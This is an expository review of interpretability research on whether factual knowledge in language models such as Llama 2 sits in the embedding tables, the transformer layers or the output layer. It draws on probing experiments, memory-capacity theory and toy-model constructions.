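The largest test uses data from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and cathedrals, and of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years. They ran each name through the model and recorded the hidden state at its last token. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude, longitude or year of death as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They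 used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training names.

Their first probe was at layer 1, after the body had already begun to process the name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with the same names and the same split into training and test sets, and added layer 0. The scores are values of R²:

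R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for name i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

| What the prediction is based on | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, embedding of the last token (layer 0) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
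| Llama 2-7B, average embedding of all the name's tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2-7B, hidden state at layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Barenholtz chose layer 24 without using the test names. The scores at that layer nearly match those Gurnee and Tegmark had published, 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for year of death. Pythia-2.8B, an open model, gave much the same results at layer 0 and somewhat lower ones in its later layers.

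Compared with always guessing the average latitude, layer 0 reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error by 29% and layer 24 reduces it by 65%. The embeddings' reduction is less than half of layer 24's, even though their R² of 0.49 is more than half of layer 24's 0.88, because R² is based on squared errors.

Layer 0 is also at a disadvantage because it holds only the last token of the name, and most names in the data have several. This matters most for people, since the last piece of a surname is a weak clue to the century, while a first name or title may be a better one. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens raises the score for year of death from 0.31 to 0.52. For places, it adds only about 0.04 for each coordinate, so the missing tokens explain little of the gap between layer 0 and layer 24.

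The last token of a place name gives some indication of its location, probably in part because many endings are regional. Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged names like "Dallas County, Iowa" into "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not just rely on the name of the state, but "County" is also a strong hint that a place is in an English-speaking country. The train-test split keeps test names out of the training set, but their tokens can still appear there in other names. A probe can therefore learn the average position of places whose names end in "County" and apply it to new ones. To that extent, the score reflects naming customs more than knowledge of particular places.

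### Continents more than coordinates

The last row of the table comes from controls that use no language model. Barenholtz predicted each place's position as the average position of the training-set places in its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so almost all the variation in the data is between countries. The matching control for people used the true century and gave an R² of 1.00 after rounding, since the dates of death span nearly 2,800 years. A vector that encodes only the country or century can therefore give a high R².

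Barenholtz looked for finer detail by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and true positions and correlating what remained. At layer 0 the correlations were 0.10 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude, so the probe hardly ordered places within a country. At layer 24 they were 0.35 and 0.23. Within continents, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.14 at layer 0, and 0.80 and 0.50 at layer 24. The embeddings mostly sort places by continent, while the later layers come much closer to the right country. Within centuries, the probe did not order people meaningfully at either layer.

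Barenholtz takes this coarseness as a reason to doubt that the model contains a map. It matters less for the question of where facts are stored, because a city's country is itself a fact, and a typical quiz question. The more important result for locating facts is that the embeddings fall well short of identifying even the country.

The low correlations within countries may also understate what the vectors contain. When Barenholtz removed everything that identified the country from the layer-24 vectors and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had apparently learned mainly to separate countries, because that reduces the overall error most. Barenholtz ran this test only on the later layers, so the embeddings could also contain finer detail that the probe missed.

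Gurnee and Tegmark also point out that some of the geography may be in the probe. A model could have one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan", without encoding where the countries are relative to each other. A probe trained on thousands of labelled places can learn where each country is and put every French name in the middle of France. The map would then come from the labels, because the vectors would contain only country membership.

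If the vectors contained a map, a probe should also work on a continent left out of its training data. Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, and probes on every kind of vector tested did worse than guessing the average. Those on Llama 2's layer 19 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier held out single countries, and their probe failed less badly. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place.

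### How word use reveals location

Information about which words occur near each other is enough to produce the rough geography in the embeddings. Barenholtz found that static embeddings such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which have one fixed vector per word learned from this information, do about as well as Llama 2's embeddings. GloVe vectors, averaged over the words of a name, scored 0.47 for latitude, 0.53 for longitude and 0.50 for year of death.

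Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why this works. Training a static embedding makes the dot product of the vectors for words i and j approximate

log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur close together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The value is high for pairs that occur together more often than chance would produce. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for place names, it depends only on the distance between the places. They then show mathematically that the main directions in which the vectors vary behave like long waves across the map. A weighted sum of a few such waves gives an approximate latitude or longitude, and a linear probe computes exactly that kind of sum. Finer positions need shorter waves, which account for less of the variation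 between vectors. This fits the finding that regions are easier to read than exact locations.

Embeddings can reflect how two places relate even if the text never mentions them together. Karkada and colleagues tested this idea with the months of the year by deleting every co-occurrence of two month names from the Wikipedia statistics. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" appear more often near some months than others. Barenholtz found similar clues for places in GloVe, where the names of places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those of places farther west were closer to "purdue" and "ucla", two American universities.

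### Which entity a name refers to

An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two towns called Springfield. To measure how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, a set of static embeddings in which every Wikipedia article has its own vector. Training fits that vector to connected articles and to the words around links to the article. The vector is the same in every context, as in other static embeddings, but it belongs to one particular town or person.

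These entity vectors scored 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Averages of ordinary word vectors from the same Wikipedia2Vec training scored 0.61 and 0.66 for the coordinates and 0.65 for year of death, so most of the gain comes from identifying the entity. On the same names, Llama 2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. The entity vectors nearly matched it on year of death but were much less precise on places. Half of Llama 2's predictions fell within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

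Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the entity vectors. Each vector is already assigned to one entity, whereas Llama 2 has to identify the entity from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. Still, they show that a single fixed vector per entity can hold most of what a linear probe finds in Llama 2.

Llama 2's embedding table has no single row for most of these places and people, and averaging the rows for the pieces of a name does not make up for the missing row. The body first has to identify which entity the name refers to, as with Diana, Princess of Wales. Barenholtz's probes do not show what the body does next. It might retrieve the location from its own weights, or combine partial information from several embedding rows in a way that a simple average cannot.

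### Answering questions with word vectors

Earlier studies had already found static embeddings competitive with transformer models. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to locate 3,527 cities and 249 countries. BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and GPT-2 did not clearly beat Word2Vec, and average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 km. On Barenholtz's much larger set of places, however, Llama 2 far outperforms every static embedding that lacks entity information. Model size and training data are likely reasons for the difference. Liétard and colleagues also found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better.

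*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) compared how well BERT and static embeddings answer factual questions. The questions came from LAMA, a benchmark with 41 kinds of fact from T-REx, which matches Wikipedia text with entries in the Wikidata database. BERT filled in the blank in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". The other method used fastText, another type of static embedding. It averaged the vectors for the subject's tokens and chose the candidate answer whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to that average.

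Both methods could choose only from a list of every answer that occurs in the data for that kind of fact. For capitals, the list held only countries. FastText with a vocabulary of a million tokens got 41.2% right, and BERT got 39.6%. Always choosing the most frequent answer would have scored 22.0%. On a harder subset that leaves out easy guesses, such as the nationality of someone with an Italian-sounding name, fastText scored 33.4% and BERT 30.7%.

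The results depend heavily on restricting the answers to a set of candidates. Dufter and colleagues split each question into finding the right type of answer and ranking the answers of that type, and they tested only the ranking. They chose this because they regard ranking as the step that takes knowledge, but they note that BERT is good at finding the right type and that static embeddings are not.

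The fastText method also receives only the subject of the question. It picks France for Paris because the two names appear in similar contexts, whether the question is about capitals or about where Paris is. If someone was born in Vienna and died in London, and both cities were on both lists of candidate answers, it would give the same city as the place of birth and the place of death. The vectors provide a strong association between two names, which often matches the fact in question.

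Vocabulary size made a large difference. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, fastText scored only 26.9%, and it did worse when a subject's name was split into several tokens. BERT's accuracy hardly depended on the number of tokens. This agrees with Barenholtz's result for entity vectors: an embedding table stores facts well when each name has its own row, and a model with a small vocabulary needs transformer layers to combine the tokens of a name.

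A static embedding model must also store everything it learns in its embedding table, whereas a transformer can divide what it learns between its table and its layers. Dufter and colleagues fed names to BERT without any context, averaged the hidden states and searched for the nearest candidate as before. This did much worse at every layer than asking BERT the question in a sentence. The strong performance of fastText therefore shows how much an embedding table can hold, but a transformer's table may hold less.

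### Facts about people, companies and films

Locations and dates are unusual facts because they vary continuously. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, probed for more typical facts, such as a person's occupation, a company's founder or a film's director. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, compile a list of 4,610 entities with 42 kinds of fact, and tested five models ranging from 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters.

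For each kind of fact, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on 80% of the entities and tested it on the rest. They trained each probe to map the hidden state of the subject, usually at the last token of its name, to a vector that points in the same direction as the LM head's row for the first token of the right answer. To test the probe, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to the probe's output.

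They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank. A right answer counts 1 in first place, ½ in second place and 1/10 in tenth place, and the score is the average over all questions. A score of 0.5 could mean that the right answer always came second, or that it came first half the time and far down the ranking otherwise.

| Category | Layer 0 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
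| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

These are averages over the five models. The best layer was usually in the second half of the network. Layer 0 scored lower in every model and category. But most of these models have well over 100,000 tokens to rank, so even 0.29 is far above chance.

Chance is too low a baseline, though, because the facts about people include gender, religion, main language and century of birth, for which a few answers cover most cases. If 80% of the people were men, a probe that always ranked "male" first and "female" second, whatever the name, would score 0.9 on gender. Ravfogel and colleagues report that their best layers clearly beat a constant guess of the most common answer, but they don't list that baseline beside the layer-0 scores. A probe could also use clues in the name itself, predicting from "Giovanni"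 that someone is a man who speaks Italian, whether or not that person ever existed.

To check that the results did not depend on data written by a language model, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx with three of the models. They kept only facts that each model could already produce, meaning that the answer's first token was among its top three predictions. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, while always guessing the most common answer would be right in 14% to 18%. Accuracy again rose from layer 0 and peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. This test supports the finding about later layers more than the one about embeddings, because the comparison with the most common answer again uses accuracy at the best layer.

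### Does the model use what a probe can read?

These experiments establish only one of the four senses of "stored", that some information can be read from the embeddings. Barenholtz makes no claim about whether Llama 2 uses that information. Ravfogel and colleagues say that their evidence for pretrained models is only correlational, and they ran their causal tests on small models trained on invented facts.

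Reviews of probing urge the same caution. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have interpreted successful probes in several ways, some better justified than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe that seems to find a grammatical category may only be recognising particular words. That concern is strongest at layer 0, where each vector depends only on its token.

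Experiments deeper in the network show that a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's hidden states down into many features and switched off selected groups. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for groups of the same size that mattered only to the probe.

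How a probe is fitted also affects whether it finds directions the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out features that don't steer the model as expected. One of its test cases is the birth year of named people at layer 8 of Llama 2-7B. Earlier research had found a direction there that does steer the answer, so a failure in this case is due to the probe. Ridge regression includes such a penalty, but that alone doesn't guarantee that Barenholtz's probes found directions the model uses.

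Direct evidence that models use date information comes only from the layers between the embedding and output layers. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2-7B whose activation tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that activation at different values while the model completed prompts ending in "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed.

Indirect evidence suggests that the model uses the regional information in its embeddings. Llama 2's input and output tables are separate, so training can adjust the input table only through the body's predictions. Any structure that training has put there probably helped the body predict text at some point. But it may have helped with ordinary word choice, such as predicting "dengue" in a passage about a tropical town, rather than with stating which country the town is in.

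None of these experiments removes the regional information to see which answers fail, or moves it to another name to see whether the model then gives that name the same location. To test whether the model uses this information, an experiment could shift the embedding row for "France" along only the longitude direction, then check whether the model places France farther east while still giving Paris as its capital.

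## Can learned embeddings hold facts by themselves?

In small models trained only on facts, a table of learned vectors can hold nearly all of the facts, and the layers after it only have to select the one requested. Other small models keep random vectors in the tables and store every fact in the layers. The two designs need a similar number of parameters, so counting parameters cannot show which one a large model resembles.

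### Two formulas for one link

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) treats a set of facts as a graph. Each entity is a node, and an edge joins two entities that appear together in training, such as France and Paris. Each entity u has a vector Φ(u), and the model must give entity v a high score after u whenever an edge joins them.

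An associative memory computes the score as

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges. The vectors are arbitrary, and any two of them are nearly at right angles, so multiplying W by the vector for France returns roughly the vector for Paris, as in the linear associative memory that ROME assumes. Someone who saw only the two vectors could not tell that France and Paris have anything to do with each other. The link is in W.

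A geometric memory has no W:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

The score is high because training has turned the two vectors towards each other. Moving one vector also changes its score with every other entity, so even pairs that never occur together in training get meaningful scores. These scores tend to be higher when a short chain of edges connects the pair. A geometric memory can therefore hold relationships that are absent from the training data, but it stores the ones in the data less exactly.

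Static embeddings such as fastText answer questions using a version of the second formula, so they can't distinguish between different questions about the same subject. A model that answers several kinds of question needs another component to act on the vectors.

### Random vectors and a trained body

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how much an associative memory can hold. They gave every input and output token a fixed random vector of length 1. Their simplest memory is a single d × d matrix, built as a sum over N facts in the same way as W.

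Random vectors overlap slightly, so each stored fact adds a little noise to the others. On average, the right answer scores 1 point more than any given rival, and the variance of this lead is about

2/d + 2N/d²

At Llama 2-7B's width of 4,096, the right answer's lead over a rival has a standard deviation of about 0.11 when the matrix stores 100,000 facts, and the right answer almost always scores highest. With a million facts, the standard deviation rises to 0.35, and at least one of the million rivals would usually score higher than the right answer. The number of facts a matrix can hold therefore grows roughly with d², its number of parameters. Using only vectors at exact right angles would allow far fewer facts, because only d of them fit into d dimensions.

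Nichani and colleagues then studied a one-layer transformer that receives a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens. In their construction, attention finds the subject and relation and adds their vectors, and the MLP layer maps the sum to the answer's vector. They proved that such a model can answer every question correctly if its number of MLP parameters grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. Without an MLP, the same holds for the attention parameters. In experiments, accuracy stayed near 100% when they shrank either the attention or the MLP and enlarged the other, provided some attention remained to find the subject and relation. The proofs assume that no two relations share a possible answer, which is true of capitals and presidents, for example.

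Both tables in these constructions contain random numbers unrelated to the facts, so the body can store facts by itself. But the researchers chose to fix the tables at random values, and Nichani and colleagues leave open whether better-chosen vectors would store facts more efficiently.

A fixed store of this kind also lets researchers separate learning facts from learning to use them. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built and froze an MLP that recovers any one of subject, relation and answer from the other two. They then trained the attention on prompts that work like "Einstein: Germany, Newton: England, Curie: ?", where the model must infer the relation before it can look up the answer. Eight training prompts were often enough for high accuracy. Evidently, a model can get much better at answering factual questions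 without any change to its stored facts.

### The path-star experiment

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied what training does when the vectors can change. They trained a GPT-style transformer from scratch on a single path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The graph had up to 50,000 nodes. In some training examples, the model had to name a neighbour of a given node, and together these examples covered every edge. In others, it received the last node of a path and had to produce the route to it from the centre.

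The first step of the route is the hard part, because the centre has many neighbours and only one leads to the right end. In the strictest version, the researchers trained the model on this step alone, for 75% of the paths, and tested it on the rest. Someone with a list of edges could find the first step by working backwards from the end, one node at a time. An associative memory would have to repeat its lookup up to ten times within one prediction, and the training gave no feedback on the intermediate nodes. Earlier theory and experiments suggest that the time needed to learn such a chain grows exponentially with its length.

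On unseen paths, the model still chose the right first step up to 100% of the time, and it stayed well above chance on the harder graphs. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task.

The model succeeded because of its learned embeddings. The vector for the last node of a path pointed in much the same direction as the vector for the first node, and less in the direction of nodes on other paths. The model can therefore find the first step without a chain of lookups, by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches that of the end node. This arrangement also appeared when the researchers trained a model only on single edges and never asked it for a route.

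It is harder to explain why training arranges the vectors this way when a lookup table in the body would fit the edges just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons and rejected all of them:

- The need to find routes can't be the cause, because training on edges alone produced the same arrangement.
- The models had room for a lookup table. Their vectors had about 400 numbers, enough for a matrix to hold roughly 160,000 associations, and on small graphs the same models learned every edge with frozen embeddings.
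- A lookup table is not harder to find. On a very small graph, it formed after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100.
- The geometric arrangement is not much more compact. In a path-star graph there are about as many edges as nodes, and by their calculation the associative store is at most twice as large.

They have a partial answer for a simpler network with no layers between the input and output tables. In that network, ordinary training gradually removes the fine detail from the vectors and leaves the few directions that describe the overall shape of the graph. They could not extend this account to networks with layers between the tables, where an associative memory is also possible.

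The experiment shows that training can move information into the embeddings even when there is no obvious need for it. It is weaker evidence about typical facts, because the edges of a path-star graph fit together into paths, whereas knowing the capital of France doesn't help you work out the capital of Peru. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative account is sufficient for unconnected facts. On large graphs, the training data also had to include every edge in both directions, which ordinary text does not guarantee.

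### A row that lists the answers

Ravfogel and colleagues study unconnected facts and several relations at once. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all its facts in the rows of the embedding table, with an MLP that contains none.

In an example with four people and two relations, each person was born in one of four cities and lives in one of the same four. Each city has a two-number code: Paris is (1, 1), Lyon (1, −1), Rome (−1, 1) and Oslo (−1, −1). A person's embedding is the code for their city of birth, followed by the code for their city of residence and then a zero.

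| Person | Born in | Lives in | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Paris | Rome | (1, 1, −1, 1, 0) |
| Ben | Lyon | Oslo | (1, −1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Cleo | Rome | Lyon | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Dev | Oslo | Paris | (−1, −1, 1, 1, 0) |

The relations have embeddings too. "Born in" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and "lives in" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), where the last number identifies which block of the person's row to read. For the question "Ana lives in", attention adds the two vectors and gets (1, 1, −1, 1, 2).

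The MLP must now keep the second block and erase the first. Write j for the last number and v for a number in block b. The MLP replaces v with

ReLU(v − 2|j − b|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − b|)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. In block 2, j equals b, so the subtracted term is zero and the formula returns v unchanged. In block 1, the formula subtracts 2 from numbers that are never larger than 1, and both parts become zero. Adding the blocks gives (−1, 1). The output table compares this with the code of each city: Rome scores 2, Paris and Oslo score 0, and Lyon scores −2.

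Nothing in the MLP refers to Ana or to Rome. If Ana moves to Oslo, only her row has to change. Adding a fifth person requires a new row but no change to the MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version with no MLP, in which one attention head for each relation makes the selection.

With more cities, the codes have to be longer so that they don't resemble one another too closely. For N subjects and R relations, the general construction needs embeddings of dimension

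d = 6R log₂N + 1

which is of order R log N. The MLP needs a number of neurons of the same order. For a million people and ten relations, d is about 1,200, less than a third of the width of a row in Llama 2-7B.

Huang and colleagues say this model's size depends only logarithmically on the number of subjects. The width and the MLP do grow that slowly, but the embedding table still needs a row for every subject, so a table for a million people holds about 1.2 billion numbers. Storage has moved from the body into the table, and the total parameter count is similar to that of a model with random embeddings, as Ravfogel and colleagues note. One practical advantage of storing facts in the table is speed, because the model reads only one row for each token but runs the whole MLP.

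Ravfogel and colleagues show that the output table can hold the facts instead when each answer belongs to just one subject and one relation. In this design, the embedding rows for subjects and relations are only labels, and a subject's row contains no information about its answers. Each answer's row in the output table consists of its subject's label and its relation's label side by side. Attention joins the two labels, and the output table maps the combination to the answer with the matching row.

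### What training finds

These constructions show what is possible, but a trained model might do something else, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation paired subjects with answers at random, giving up to 65,536 facts with no pattern to exploit. The models had separate input and output tables.

With trained embeddings, the models learned every fact at a width of 128, even with 16 relations. When the researchers froze the input table at its random starting values, the models still reached perfect accuracy, but with 16 relations they needed a width of 512. Because the MLP grew with the width, its size increased from about 131,000 weights to 2.1 million.

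The models with a frozen input table show that facts don't have to be stored there. They don't quite show that the body held all the facts, because the researchers still trained the output table. Nichani and colleagues prove that the body can hold all the facts when both tables are random.

The gap between trained and frozen tables also widened as the number of subjects grew. Ravfogel and colleagues kept the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and looked for the smallest width at which a model got 95% of the facts right. When they trained the input table, each doubling of the number of subjects raised the required width by about the same amount, as the theory predicts. With a frozen table and an MLP of fixed size, each doubling roughly doubled the required width.

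To check where the facts were stored in the trained models, the researchers fitted a linear map for each relation from the subjects' embeddings to the vectors of the right answers. They tested this map, which they call a linear readout, on subjects left out of the fitting. The map gave the right answer almost every time in models with enough capacity. With frozen embeddings, it did no better than chance.

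This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe of a pretrained model's embeddings, because such a probe may rely on clues in the names. Here, the facts are random, so nothing about the other subjects helps to guess the answer for a new one, and the answer has to be in that subject's own row.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information the map extracts. They made the smallest change to a subject's vector that would, according to the map, swap one answer for another. The model usually gave the new answer and kept its old answers to questions about other relations.

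In the transfer test, the researchers froze a trained model and invented a new set of random facts. They used the fitted maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode the new facts, then put these vectors into the embedding table. With no further training, the frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. It can't have learned these facts, because they were invented after it was trained. In models trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy on the same test was close to chance.

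This test is the reverse of the MLP swap by Garcia and colleagues, and in both cases the training set-up influenced where the facts were stored. Garcia and colleagues started with an MLP that already held the facts, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small MLP and a table together.

### Mistakes that give the storage away

Ravfogel and colleagues found that when a model is too small to store all its facts, the kind of mistake it makes depends on where the facts are stored. If one embedding row holds all the answers for a subject, a row that is too small should make the model confuse those answers. For example, the model might name the city where Ana was born when asked where she lives.

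At a width of 48, a model with trained embeddings got 59% of 65,536 facts right. In 84% of its errors, it gave the same subject's answer to a different question. Random guessing would do that 0.37% of the time. A model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy (55%) did so in 39% of its errors. The pattern is therefore far stronger with geometric memory, though it also occurs without it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that some false statements by large models could have a similar origin.

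Questions that chain several facts together, such as "Who is the mother of Ana's wife?", are also hard for this kind of store. With R relations and k steps, each subject has Rᵏ possible chains, too many for one row to list. The difficulty disappears if the model first writes down the wife's name, because the row for that name then becomes part of the input. With 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out each intermediate name were nearly perfect on chains of up to four steps. Models that had to answer immediately did much worse as the number of steps and relations grew.

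This is compatible with the path-star result, where the model covered up to ten steps at once. A path has no branches, so one direction shared by all its nodes is enough to find its first step, a shortcut that doesn't work for random relations.

### Real facts in a one-layer model

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model with 7.3 million parameters on English sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The model learned the sentences almost perfectly. The readout from the embeddings, averaged over all the words of a name, ranked the right answer first for 71% of the facts about held-out subjects. After the transformer layer, the figure fell to 52%.

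In pretrained models, by contrast, probes do better on later layers than on the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues explain the drop in the small model by the layer's task at that position, which is to predict the next word of the sentence. That word is usually not the answer, so preserving the answers there would do little to help the prediction.

Some of the 71% must come from easy facts such as gender, and from words that several names share. Still, the result shows that an embedding table can learn a good deal of factual content from sentences as well as from random symbols. The readout also depends on how the model divides names into tokens. It exceeded 97% in a similar experiment that gave every entity a single token.

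### How much could Llama 2's tables hold?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts fit into a model of a given size. They trained GPT-2-style models on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects of study and employers. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must contain to reproduce them as well as it did.

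Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at best about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also cites a later estimate, by Morris and colleagues, of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, the 262 million parameters in Llama 2-7B's two tables could hold about 0.5 billion bits, compared with 13.5 billion for the whole model. A single row of 4,096 numbers could hold about 8,200 bits. One of the invented biographies contains about 48 bits, excluding the name, so a row could in principle hold about 170 of them.

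This calculation gives a rough bound on the capacity available, but it is not evidence that Llama 2 uses that capacity to store facts. The 2-bit figure is an average over whole models, of which embeddings were only a small part. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the 3,275 embedding rows whose tokens appeared in the biographies. In GPT-2 small, these rows contain about 2.5 million of the 88 million parameters counted, or less than 3%. The people's names were also combinations of shared first, middle and last names, so no row belonged to one person. Nearly all of the facts must therefore have been stored in the body of the model.

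Allen-Zhu and Li's results also offer evidence about where the body of the model stores facts. After 1,000 exposures, models without MLP layers stored about as many bits per parameter as models with them, so attention can hold many facts. After 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. In a model close to its storage capacity, removing the last layer could destroy a much larger share of the knowledge than that layer's share of the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model does not store its facts separately in individual layers.

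A table can probably reach a similar density if each row belongs to one entity. In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, each answer was one of 4,096 options, which takes at most 12 bits to specify. A row of 128 numbers held 16 answers, or up to 192 bits. That is at most 1.5 bits per number, although the MLP and the output table may have stored some of this information.

In Llama 2, by contrast, the row for "ort", a piece of "northeastern", has as many dimensions as the row for "France", but there are hardly any facts about "ort" to store in it. Every row must also represent how its token is used in a sentence. And training updates an input row only when its token appears, so it has few chances to store anything in the row for a rare name.

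### From one layer to thirty-two

In the one-layer models, a subject's embedding row is the only vector specific to that subject that the MLP receives. In a deep model, the early layers could build such a vector from a row that is only a label. Geva and colleagues describe such a process, in which early MLP layers enrich the subject's representation before attention extracts the property.

The enriched vector would look just like a row in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, but its facts would have come from the MLP weights below it. Geometric and associative memory can therefore be two stages of the same process. Noroozizadeh and colleagues allow for geometric memory in any layer and say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

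Most of the experiments also use random facts, which are the hardest to store because none helps to predict another. Real facts overlap, so that someone born in Lyon, for example, probably speaks French. An embedding table could save space by using one direction for "French" to store birthplace, language and nationality. Ravfogel and colleagues expect real embeddings to reflect such regularities, but their theory does not cover them.

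Nearly all of these experiments give each entity its own token, which is their largest difference from a real model. In Llama 2, "France" has an embedding row that could hold its capital, continent and currency, but most people, including Diana, Princess of Wales, have no row of their own.

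## What does the output layer contribute to factual answers?

The rows of the LM head hold information about how common each word is and what categories it belongs to. There is very little evidence on whether they also hold particular facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of.

### From hidden state to answer

A token's logit is the dot product of its output row with the final hidden state. Suppose that vectors had only three numbers, that the row for "Paris" was (1, 2, 0) and that the row for "Rome" was (1, 0, 2). After "The capital of France is", the body produces the hidden state (3, 2, 0.5). The scores are

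Paris: 3×1 + 2×2 + 0.5×0 = 7

Rome: 3×1 + 2×0 + 0.5×2 = 4

"Paris" scores 3 points higher than the other answer. If the prompt is about Italy instead and the body produces the hidden state (3, 0.5, 2), the two scores swap. The output layer's rows are the same for both prompts. They provide a code for each answer, and the hidden state links the question to the right code.

The same three numbers could instead mean "capital city", "French" and "Italian". The row for "Paris" would then contain most of the fact, and the body would only have to copy "French" from the word "France" and signal that the prompt calls for a capital. The logits would be identical under either interpretation, so they can't show which is right.

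*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) stores facts that a user mentions, such as a person's job, in a memory outside the model Qwen3-4B, and uses the model's output rows only as codes for the answers. To answer a question from this memory, the system inserts a vector into the attention of layer 35, the second-to-last layer, as the model produces the first token of its reply. The vector is the output row for the answer, such as "chef", rescaled to the length of a hidden state. The model answered correctly for 7 of 8 test facts. A small network trained to produce suitable vectors had learned all 68 of its training facts but failed on all 8 new ones. Eight facts is a very small test, but the success of the output rows is expected, because a hidden state that points along a row gives that row's token a high score.

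One can also picture the LM head as a map. For a hidden state h and a row u,

h · u = ½(|h|² + |u|² − |h − u|²)

so the winning token is the one whose row lies nearest to h, with an allowance for longer rows. This divides the space of hidden states into cells with flat walls, at most one for each token. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the cells reveal meaning that the rows alone do not. But the rows, plus any fixed bonus per token, determine the cells completely. The cells can make information easier to see but can't add any, and the body still decides where each hidden state lands.

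### The direct path

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the token embedding is still part of the sum when it reaches the LM head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the direct path. Leaving out normalisation, it adds

uⱼ · eᵢ

to the score of token j when the current token is i, where eᵢ is a row of the input table and uⱼ a row of the output table. The score depends on nothing but this pair of tokens. A model with no layers between its tables could do no better than learn how often each token follows each other one. In a full transformer, the direct path helps with pairs that general rules of grammar don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

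Llama 2-7B's vocabulary allows about a billion pairs of tokens, but its embedding and output tables together contain only 262 million numbers, so they could store statistics about those pairs only in compressed form.

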